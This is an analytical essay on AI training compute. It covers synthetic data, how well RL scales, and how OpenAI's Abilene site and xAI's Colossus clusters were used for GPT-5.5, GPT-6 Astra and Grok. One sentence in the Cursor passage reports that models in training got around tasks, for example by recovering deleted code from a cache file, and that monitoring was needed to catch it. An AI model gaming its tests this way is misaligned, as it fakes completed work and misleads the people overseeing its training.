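The best-documented case of synthetic data used very little compute. DeepSeek used a model it had already trained with RL to write about 600,000 worked solutions, and added 200,000 examples from earlier work. Epoch AI estimates the set at about 6.4 billion tokens. Two passes through it were enough to make the base model a competent reasoner. According to *DeepSeek R1*, producing the data took 5,000 H800-hours, an amount of compute that Abilene could supply in under 20 seconds.

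A lab can also use another company's model as the teacher. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on solutions from R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models then needed little RL. Nvidia used about 140,000 H100-hours for RL, under 1% of the compute used to pretrain the Meta model it started from.

Models can write tasks as well as solutions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for Composer 2. In one method, an agent receives a working codebase with many tests and deletes a feature without breaking the rest. The model in training must rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it has. In some rollouts the model found ways around the work, such as recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch these cases. Making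 a task takes at least one agent session, but the model then attempts it many times, so the attempts probably use much more compute.

The volume of synthetic data could become large if labs use it for pretraining. If a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters generated 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain its base model, the job would take Abilene about 16 hours at 2 FLOP per parameter per token and 10% utilization. If the lab kept only one draft in ten, it would take about a week. Generating 2,000 trillion tokens, a size Epoch AI has considered for very large future runs, would take about three months even if the lab kept everything.

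Generating synthetic data could therefore occupy a gigawatt site for months mainly if a lab wanted the data for a giant pretraining run. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected a leading lab to use 20% of its compute to generate synthetic data in 2027. That forecast assumes a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, and disclosed cases fall far below it.

The pretraining run of a large model built mainly to teach smaller ones should count as pretraining demand, because a lab that pays for it believes a bigger base model has capabilities worth passing on, even if no customer ever uses the model directly. Generating text with that model afterward is inference, and one teacher can serve many students, so a lab can spend heavily on generating data without spending heavily on pretraining. A good teacher also doesn't have to be big. o3-mini was a cheap model, and OpenAI trained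 GPT-4.5 on data from smaller models. If the generated text goes into a later pretraining run, though, generating it is part of the cost of that run. Denain and Wu leave it out of final training runs, so the low share they report for those runs understates how much of a lab's compute supports pretraining.

### How well RL scales

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI governance, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025) that RL would soon become a poor investment. He started from OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 fit this pattern, with the score rising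 from 26% to 88% as compute grew by about four orders of magnitude.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that letting a model think 1,000 times longer improves it about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, which was roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as longer thinking, the same improvement would take about a million times more RL compute.

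Labs had scaled RL anyway because it started as a tiny share of the cost of training. If RL added 1% to that cost, making it ten times larger raised the total by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close. Epoch AI had also expected RL to catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and its growth to slow from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year.

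Ord's million-fold figure is a rough estimate. It relies on an RL slope that Ord read off OpenAI's training curves, which cover only AIME, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart. Ord then combined that slope with a separate rule of thumb, and an error in either compounds over six orders of magnitude.

In the discussion under *How Well Does RL Scale*, Ord linked RL's poor scaling to how little a model learns from each rollout, often just whether the answer was right. A commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob objected that if RL were less efficient by a constant factor, its curve would shift without becoming flatter. A flatter curve requires efficiency to fall as training goes on, and one possible cause is longer answers. R1's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, compute grows with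 the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the updates. Jacob guessed that matching the gain from multiplying pretraining by some factor would require multiplying RL by that factor to the power of 1.5 to 2, rather than Ord's 3. A hundredfold increase in pretraining would then match a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in RL, which is still large but far below the millionfold increase implied by Ord's exponent. Ord agreed that length probably explained part of the slope.

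Another commenter said Ord had missed the purpose of RL, which is to raise the level at which longer thinking stops helping. As evidence, the commenter noted that newer models beat older ones when both think for a long time. Ord agreed but replied that users then have to pay for the longer thinking every time, and that people who pay about a dollar a day for AI won't pay a thousand. The commenter expected businesses to pay much more once models could complete longer and more valuable tasks. If the commenter is right, RL creates demand for inference, and a lab would want the same large site for that.

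In another reply, a commenter argued that RL might take 70% of a lab's compute because it teaches skills that pretraining on ordinary text cannot, even if a calculation based on skills that both can teach put RL's best share at 5%. The same commenter expected natural text to run short at pretraining runs of 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, about the size of a 90-day run at Abilene, but expected RL to have no such limit.

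Later research partly supports a growing role for RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted one formula to pretraining and RL and found that the best share of compute for RL rises with the total budget. But its budgets ranged from 1e17 to 1e21 FLOP, and Abilene could do a pretraining run more than two million times larger than the top of that range.

Cursor's scores give a rare look at what a large increase in RL bought on a fixed base model.

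| Model | Change from the previous version | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | | 38.0 | 40.0 | 56.9 |
| Composer 1.5 | 20 times the RL, same base model | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | new base model, more pretraining on code, new RL run | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |

Using twenty times as much RL added 6 to 9 points on these coding tests. The next version, Composer 2, gained 8 to 17 points, but Cursor changed several things in that version, and the new base model alone scored only 36.0 on CursorBench. The table is consistent with Ord's view that further gains from RL on a fixed base take more and more compute, but it doesn't show how much of Composer 2's gain came from the new base.

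### Why RL depends on the base model

The compute needed to generate a token or train on it is proportional to the model's active parameters, so a base model with ten times as many active parameters needs about ten times as much compute for each rollout. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guide from Google DeepMind, parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion, so ten times the pretraining compute gives a model about 3.2 times as large. A lab that scaled up pretraining this way and kept its RL tasks unchanged would need roughly three times as much compute for RL.

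It might accept that cost because a better base model learns more from each rollout. RL works only if some attempts succeed, since a model that fails every time can't tell which attempts to imitate. Cursor tested the link by giving three copies of a smaller open model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then putting each through the same RL run. The copies that predicted code better also earned higher rewards. Three versions of one model are thin evidence, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found the same relationship, and that models pretrained on more data improved faster as RL compute grew.

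The compute that rollouts require can also lead a lab to keep its base model small, since a smaller model allows many more rollouts on the same number of chips. A site full of RL jobs could therefore belong to a lab that has stopped enlarging its base models, or to one whose newest base model is so large that its rollouts fill the site. An outsider would need to know the model's size to tell which, and labs rarely publish it.

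Cursor relied heavily on RL and built two versions of Composer on Moonshot's model. It could have kept using other companies' base models, but it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times the total compute.

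## OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene

Abilene is better evidence than most clusters because OpenAI has named models it trained there, including GPT-5.5, its flagship model of April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which followed that September. But "training" can mean pretraining, RL or both, and outsiders disagree with OpenAI about how it used Abilene for GPT-5.5.

### The site and its growth

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data center program that OpenAI runs with Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Crusoe built the campus, and OpenAI uses Oracle's chips there through Oracle's cloud service. Crusoe has said each of the eight buildings holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The chips are in racks of 72, a design Nvidia calls GB200 NVL72.

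Work on the land began in May 2024, and Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025. Epoch AI has estimated when each building began operating. The last column of the table below adds 40% overhead to Epoch AI's IT power figures.

| Date | Buildings running | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Facility power at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 50,000 | 127,000 | 103 MW | 0.14 GW |
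| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 100,000 | 255,000 | 206 MW | 0.29 GW |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 200,000 | 509,000 | 412 MW | 0.58 GW |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 300,000 | 764,000 | 618 MW | 0.87 GW |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1.15 GW |

Public statements about the site often don't specify whether they mean IT power or facility power. On April 22, 2026, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational in Abilene, which matches the IT power of two buildings. Five days earlier, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had put the site's facility power at 0.6 gigawatts, assuming that four buildings were running. Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth buildings started running in late May. If that is right, OpenAI had only about 100,000 chips in Abilene when it released GPT-5.5.

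The September date is less exact. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that day that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, so some may have opened during the summer.

The size of OpenAI's runs gives some idea of how the buildings are networked. Nvidia says it worked with OpenAI to start up the first cluster of 100,000 chips in GB200 racks, and credits GPT-5.5 to that cluster. At 50,000 chips per building, it would span two buildings. OpenAI says that Astra used more than 100,000 chips, which would take part of a third building unless Crusoe rounded down its per-building figure. If those chips pretrained Astra, a fast network must also connect the buildings, but if they ran rollouts, ordinary links between buildings would have been enough.

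### The expansion that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts of facility power. By April 2026 it had dropped the extra 900 megawatts and, according to Epoch AI, decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe for the 900 megawatts next door. Epoch AI gives no further reason for OpenAI's decision, but it lists Stargate's US sites, where the capacity could go.

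| Site | Planned facility power | Planned H100-equivalents | Construction began | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 1.0 million | Q2 2024 | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 4.2 million | Q3 2025 | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 4.6 million | Q4 2025 | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 2.5 million | Q3 2025 | SoftBank |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 2.6 million | Q1 2026 | Oracle |
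| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 2.9 million | Q4 2025 | Oracle |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | under 0.3 million | Q4 2025 | SoftBank |

Abilene will be the second-smallest site by computing capacity because the later sites should get newer chips that do more computation per watt. Epoch AI projected the later sites' capacity from the trend in chip efficiency, so those figures are less certain than Abilene's.

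OpenAI's decision to drop the Abilene expansion is weak evidence that it had lost interest in giant runs. A lab that wanted to do the largest possible run in one place might have kept the expansion, but OpenAI gave up little by moving it to Shackelford County. The campus there is just across the county line, so a short fiber link could join it to Abilene. If its chips keep the H100's ratio between 8-bit and 16-bit speed, that campus alone could do a pretraining run of about 9.7e27 FLOP, roughly 460 times GPT-4's compute, in 90 days at 30% utilization.

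OpenAI's decision to give up 900 megawatts is better evidence that it can change its plans cheaply, since Crusoe had another customer for the capacity by mid-April. OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it wants to add capacity in a way that "preserves flexibility as technology and demand evolve". OpenAI did keep all eight buildings that Crusoe had started, and leaving a finished building would presumably cost more than dropping a plan.

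The same post announced that OpenAI had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, with more than 3 gigawatts added in the previous 90 days. That total included capacity not yet in operation. By Epoch AI's dates, Abilene was drawing about 0.3 gigawatts at that point, and none of the other six sites had opened.

### Where OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5

OpenAI wrote in that post, on April 29, that it had trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, but it didn't say which stages of training it meant, which was already in dispute. When the model came out on April 23, OpenAI and Nvidia both linked it to a cluster of 100,000 chips in GB200 racks. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) replied the next day in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, a SemiAnalysis article, that this training was "post-training (RL) only" and had never reached that scale.

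Kan and colleagues agree with OpenAI that GPT-5.5 has a new base model, and call it OpenAI's first scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5. Before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that a coming model, code-named Spud, was "a new base, as a new pretrain", with perhaps two years of research behind it. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that Spud was GPT-5.5. Kan and colleagues disagree with OpenAI's account only on whether the pretraining took place on the Abilene cluster.

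All of these statements rest on the word of the people making them. Brockman is well placed to know, since he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the infrastructure for large training runs, but he didn't tell Kantrowitz where the run took place. Nvidia, which sold the chips, wrote that the cluster had "completed multiple large-scale training runs", which could include RL. Kan and colleagues named no source for their correction. OpenAI had let their team test GPT-5.5 before launch, but testing a finished model doesn't reveal which chips it was pretrained on.

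Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the SemiAnalysis article, also claims that the pretraining used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Kan and colleagues' passage on GPT-5.5 doesn't mention Hopper, so this may be the newsletter's inference.

Nvidia's earlier statements show how loosely companies can use the word "trained". Nvidia wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on both Hopper chips and GB200 racks. It then described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released two months later, as trained entirely on GB200 racks. Labs often build several quick releases on one base model. If OpenAI did so here, "entirely" may refer only to the training done after the base model.

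The dates allow either account. Abilene's first building was running by late September 2025, and in 90 days its chips could have done a pretraining run of this size:

50,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.30 × 7.8e6 ≈ 2.9e26 FLOP

Here 2.5e15 is the peak speed of a Blackwell chip on 16-bit numbers, about two and a half times an H100's. The result is 1.4 times GPT-4.5's compute, based on Karpathy's figure. OpenAI could also have pretrained the model on older chips elsewhere. A run as large as GPT-4.5's needs about 91,000 H100s for 90 days, and by You's estimate OpenAI already had several times that many AI chips in early 2025.

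Altman gave the fullest public description of the run while it was still going. At an infrastructure conference on March 11, 2026, he said that OpenAI was "training right now on the first site in Abilene" and that he expected the model to be the best in the world, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He described a researcher typing a command and a huge number of chips starting on "one huge computation altogether", which sounds like pretraining.

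The March 11 date suggests Altman was describing RL, though. Nvidia's engineers and the SemiAnalysis team had been using GPT-5.5 for a few weeks before its release, so OpenAI must have had a nearly finished model by early April. A model that close to completion would normally have finished pretraining by March 11. Altman was also explaining AI to investors and builders, and may not have chosen his words with the stages of training in mind.

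OpenAI also had a good reason to save its new racks for RL. Abilene's chips do only about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as H100s would on the same power, but Nvidia claims that a GB200 rack produces 50 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the previous generation. This marketing figure probably reflects a favorable case, though large models do run much better when 72 chips share their memory. A lab with both kinds of chips would therefore gain most by pretraining on the old ones and running RL, with its long rollouts, on the new ones.

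Kan and colleagues are therefore probably right about what Abilene was doing in March. Their claim that it did no pretraining for GPT-5.5 is harder to check, because the first building had months to spare before then. OpenAI paid for a larger pretraining run wherever the chips were, so the new base model shows renewed interest in pretraining. The location matters more for judging Abilene, because if Kan and colleagues are right, OpenAI's first flagship job there didn't need the whole site to work in sync.

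### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it told reporters that this was its largest training run ever and had used more than 100,000 GPUs (Nvidia's term for its AI chips) at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. This implies that no single run for GPT-5.5 used more than that, which fits a cluster of two buildings.

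Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave the figure of 100,000 GPUs in a post quoted by The Next Web (2026), and added that 400,000 more were "coming online next". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) at one point describes the 100,000 GPUs as server racks. At 72 chips per rack, that would be 7.2 million chips, or 18 times as many as Abilene holds.

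Stratechery asked Brockman whether Astra was a new pretrain, and he declined to discuss its internal details. OpenAI's written statements suggest that it was. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The model's system card, a safety document, lists improvements that begin with the composition of the pretraining data, and changing that composition normally requires a new pretraining run. INDmoney, an investment website, gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, a week after GPT-5.5 came out. Such a late cutoff is consistent with a new pretrain, but a lab can also add recent text to an existing base model with a short extra run.

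According to ChatSlide's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived With GPT-6 Astra*, which cites Wikipedia, OpenAI's Aidan Clark told reporters that the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs for the first time. That would answer the main question about Astra, but the account is third-hand. Axios's report on OpenAI's briefing and Brockman both mention only a training run, without specifying pretraining.

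If the 100,000 chips did spend 90 days on pretraining, the sum is:

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.30 × 7.8e6 ≈ 5.8e26 FLOP

This is about 28 times GPT-4's compute and, by Karpathy's figure, 2.8 times GPT-4.5's. By McGrew's logarithmic rule, the increase over GPT-4.5 would bring a bit less than half the gain of a tenfold increase. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the compute would cost about $1.1 billion.

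OpenAI hasn't disclosed the exact number of chips, how long they ran, their utilization, or how it divided the time between pretraining and RL. Reasonable guesses about these give very different estimates of the compute used for pretraining.

| What the chips might have done | Pretraining compute | RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips: 90 days of pretraining at 30% utilization | 5.8e26 FLOP | none |
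| 100,000 chips: 45 days of pretraining at 30%, then 45 days of RL at 10% | 2.9e26 FLOP | 1.0e26 FLOP |
| 100,000 chips: 90 days of RL at 10%, on a base from elsewhere | unknown | 1.9e26 FLOP |
| 150,000 chips: 120 days of pretraining at 40% | 1.6e27 FLOP | none |

The first three rows have the same GPU count, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Brockman also told Stratechery that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment. If he was counting all of Astra's training, the share for pretraining would be even smaller.

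The last row is unlikely because OpenAI had only 126 days between the knowledge cutoff and the release. If the newest text was in the pretraining data from the start, a 90-day run would have left five weeks for RL and for safety testing, which Axios says OpenAI extended. The run could have started earlier if OpenAI added the newest text partway through. Interruptions would also have cut into the total. Altman said in March that a storm had already brought Abilene down "for a little while".

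People outside OpenAI also can't tell from Astra's results which stage produced its gains, because the company changed the pretraining, the RL and the alignment work together. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, against 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the score rose only from 60.9 to 61.2.

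Prices are a rough clue to model size. Developers pay $10 per million input tokens for Astra, $5 for GPT-5.5 and $2.50 for GPT-5.4. The increases are consistent with a series of larger base models, but OpenAI may also simply be charging more for better models while chips are scarce.

### Renewed pretraining in an oversized site

OpenAI clearly went back to investing in pretraining. Within about a year of releasing GPT-5, it had pretrained a bigger base for GPT-5.5 and then, probably, another for Astra. SemiAnalysis challenged OpenAI's account of the Abilene cluster but agrees that the company scaled up its pretraining. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the stages of training multiply each other, and that a better base model learns faster in RL and makes fewer mistakes. Cursor's small experiments are consistent with this.

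But Brockman also said that OpenAI doesn't necessarily make a model as big as it can, because it has to run that model cheaply during RL and for customers. He described the goal as the best combination of intelligence and cost. A lab with that goal may pretrain new base models often and still never use a whole gigawatt to train one.

Astra fits that pattern so far. Its 100,000 chips draw about 0.29 gigawatts with overhead, roughly 3% of the power planned for Stargate's seven US sites, and are a quarter of the 400,000 chips that Abilene held in November 2026. Runs of this size can't explain the buildout, so OpenAI must expect either much larger runs or a great deal of other work, and its plans allow for both. Huang's figure of 400,000 GPUs exactly matches the total for Abilene's eight buildings, and 90 days of pretraining on all of them would give about four times Astra's compute, but Huang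 didn't say that they would work on a single run. Altman said in March that OpenAI is also designing an inference-only chip, which it hopes to use at scale by the end of the year.

Astra's share of the site was larger during training than the one-quarter figure suggests. Abilene had about 100,000 chips until late May and, by Epoch AI's dates, about 200,000 for most of the summer. Astra therefore used at least half of the running chips while OpenAI trained it, and possibly all of them in the early weeks. The last two buildings opened around November 1, two months after the release, so OpenAI couldn't have used the full site for Astra.

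## xAI's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI has a freer hand with its data centers than OpenAI has in Abilene. It chose the chips, the network and the workload at its two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, so their design is more direct evidence of what the lab itself wanted.

In October 2026 Musk said that three buildings at Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, each hold about 220,000 GB300 chips (the rack version of Nvidia's B300) on a network for training. He said a fourth building, with about 200,000 chips, is for inference and has less than half the fiber. By that count, 660,000 of the 860,000 chips, or 77%, are in buildings meant for training. This is the clearest design evidence of a focus on training at any of the gigawatt sites. But xAI's new owner, SpaceX, now rents out much of its capacity to other AI companies, and Grok 5, the model that was supposed to justify the site, is more than eight months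 late.

### From a factory shell to a gigawatt

xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory into Colossus 1 in April 2024. SpaceX writes in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, that xAI had the first 100,000 H100s running in 122 days. By February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site had 200,000 chips, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them. OpenAI didn't pass 100,000 until GPT-6 Astra in 2026, though Astra's newer chips had about 1.7 times the combined peak speed.

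Land clearing for Colossus 2 started on February 28, 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. SpaceX absorbed xAI in a merger that took effect on February 2, 2026. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 with those in its *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026. The last column again adds 40% for cooling and other overhead.

| Date | Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Facility power at peak |
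|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 0.19 GW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 0.39 GW |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 230,000 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 0.48 GW |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 0.33 GW |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW | 0.69 GW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1.32 GW |
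| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | 2.14 GW |

On January 17, 2026, Musk called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" in a post quoted by 3DTested, a hardware site. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts of IT power that week, or about a third of a gigawatt with overhead. It did not pass a gigawatt until some time between early April and mid-June.

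SpaceX repeated the claim in its June prospectus, which calls xAI the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". It reaches a gigawatt by adding the two sites together. The clusters it lists for Colossus 2 at that point total 430 megawatts. SpaceX's measure, "nameplate compute draw", multiplies the number of installed chips by their rated power, regardless of how heavily they are used. Its engineers also had trouble linking Colossus 1 to the company's other campuses, so xAI probably never used the full gigawatt for a single job.

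SpaceX's capital spending on AI rose from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion in 2025, and reached $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, three times as much as in the same period of 2025. It has totaled $26.5 billion since the start of 2023, less than the $31.5 billion Epoch AI estimates for the equipment running at both sites in April 2026. SpaceX says it leases some of its processors, which may explain the gap.

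### Three buildings for training, one for inference

Musk tends to round up, so his October description needs checking, but SpaceX's prospectus supports it. The prospectus lists a first cluster of 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and a next phase of at least 220,000 more GB300s. These add up to 440,000 chips, or two buildings of the size Musk described. (GB200s and GB300s do 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed.) Epoch AI expects the third building to be complete in February 2027 and doesn't list a fourth, so only about half of the 860,000 chips were running in the summer of 2026.

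Under the same assumptions as for Abilene, 90 days at 30% utilization, one of the training buildings could do a pretraining run of this size:

220,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.30 × 7.8e6 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

That is about 60 times GPT-4's compute and, by Karpathy's figure, six times GPT-4.5's. If fast links join all three buildings, the total is 3.9e27 FLOP, or about 18 times GPT-4.5's.

SpaceX left more than half of the fiber out of the fourth building, which is for inference, so it evidently doesn't buy a training network by default and probably expects to use the ones it bought for the other three. Those networks would be weaker evidence of training plans if all four buildings had them, because SpaceX might only be protecting itself against a change of plans, as Microsoft may have done at Fairwater.

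Training includes RL, however, and Grok 4 already used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The earlier estimates for R1 and more conventional models put 60% to 83% of RL chip time in rollouts, which don't need a site-wide network. A lab that planned to do only RL could therefore put 17% to 40% of its chips on a dense network and house the rest more cheaply. SpaceX has put 77% of its chips on a dense network. Some of those chips may well run rollouts, but the share is hard to explain unless SpaceX plans large pretraining runs.

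The case for pretraining is weaker if the latest building counts most. Musk bought the third building when rivals were also racing for capacity, and presented it as an addition to training compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk to expand xAI's training capacity to a monstrous 2 gigawatts*. If the inference building came later, as the numbering suggests, the most recent choice was to add inference capacity. By then SpaceX had customers paying billions of dollars a year for such capacity.

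### The models in training

Colossus 1 began as a training-only site. In a 2025 post quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, Musk wrote that all 230,000 chips were training Grok "in a single supercluster" while cloud companies handled inference. xAI was paying other companies to serve its users so that it could keep its own chips for training, which shows a strong preference for training.

xAI planned to train much larger models on Colossus 2. Musk gave the first details of Grok 5 at an investment conference in November 2025, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The model was to have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and to come out in the first quarter of 2026. On April 8, 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

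SpaceX also told investors in its prospectus that it expected training to scale "toward multiple trillions of parameters", and that this could bring a step change in the models' reasoning and overall intelligence. A company can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus, so this is stronger evidence than a post by Musk, though the wording is cautious and the law gives forecasts some protection.

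xAI was training seven models at once on Colossus 2, so no single run could have used the whole coherent cluster. The site had about 220,000 chips in April. If the seven models had shared them equally, each would have had about 31,000, enough for 1.8e26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly less than GPT-4.5's training compute. The two largest models presumably received more than an equal share.

Nor do parameter counts reveal how much compute the runs needed, because that depends on the active parameters. Two extreme cases for the 6-trillion-parameter model show how wide the range is:

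| | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | Compared with GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters active, 20 tokens for each | 6 trillion | 120 trillion | 4.3e27 FLOP | about 20 times |
| Same active share as DeepSeek's R1 | 330 billion | 50 trillion (assumed) | 1.0e26 FLOP | about half |

The first would occupy all three training buildings for about 100 days, and the second would occupy one building for a week. A design close to the second is much more likely, because models with all their parameters active are very expensive to run, but even that leaves a wide range. As 凤凰网 notes, xAI hasn't published Grok 5's final size, active parameter count or training compute.

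The models SpaceX released were smaller. Grok 4.3 came out in April 2026 and Grok 4.5 in July. Grok 4.5 reportedly has 1.5 trillion parameters, and a later run had 2 trillion. SiliconANGLE called Grok 4.5 the company's largest model, but Musk's account of Grok 5 implies that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters. "Largest" may refer to training compute, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Either way, SpaceX had the capacity for a 10-trillion-parameter run but was still selling models a fraction of that size, probably because they cost less to run and to train with RL.

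In late May SpaceX told investors it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, but the model was still unreleased in early December. Several versions of Grok 4.8 were in testing. On November 10 Musk told a user that Grok 4.8 could not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, but that he thought Grok 5 should be able to surpass it in perhaps two or three months.

Musk attributes the slow progress to software. A team that included engineers from SpaceX's Starlink and Starship programs spent six to eight months rewriting the code for training, RL and inference from scratch. A lab doesn't do this if its runs are going well. The delay is therefore poor evidence about returns to pretraining, because a lab can judge those returns only after it has trained a bigger base model properly.

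### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, more than 220,000 chips drawing over 300 megawatts. Less than a year earlier, Musk had reserved the site for training Grok, but it would now serve the users of a rival's model. SpaceX described the deal in its prospectus as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

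*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on why the capacity was unused. According to the report, SpaceX ran into network delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site had aging network equipment and chips from different generations, whereas the newer buildings use only Blackwell chips. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* (Tom's Hardware) also blames the mixture of chips.

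The distance itself can't have been the problem, since Microsoft plans to train across 700 miles. The more likely causes are the switches, the software and the amount of fiber between the campuses. SpaceX could have fixed all of these with enough money and time, but it evidently decided that 230,000 older chips weren't worth the effort.

Live in the Future, a news site, cites reports of an internal xAI memo saying that Colossus 1 was running at about 11% utilization, against a usual 35% to 45%. This doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were idle, but at 11%, Colossus 1's 230,000 chips would do only as much useful work as 63,000 chips at 40%.

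The mixture of chips explains only a small part of the shortfall. If xAI gave every chip an equal share of each batch, the 30,000 GB200s, which are about two and a half times as fast as the other chips, would finish early and sit idle. The site would then do the work of 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of about a sixth. This would lower a healthy 40% to 33%, and engineers can avoid much of the loss by giving faster chips more of the batch. Most of the shortfall must have come from the network, the software or failures.

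Utilization also depends on the workload. Denain and Wu put it at 5% to 20% for RL, so 11% would be ordinary for a cluster that was mostly running rollouts. xAI did a great deal of RL at this site for Grok 4. If the memo averaged over all jobs, the figure may be normal for an RL cluster, but if it covered only pretraining, the cluster was working very badly. The reports are second-hand and don't make clear which jobs the memo covered.

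### The Anthropic lease

SpaceX published the price two weeks after the announcement. According to a passage of the prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity grew, and either party can leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the total, but the 90-day clause makes it much less certain. All the cloud contracts SpaceX signed in the second quarter of 2026 came to only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE, probably because SpaceX counted only what customers couldn't cancel.

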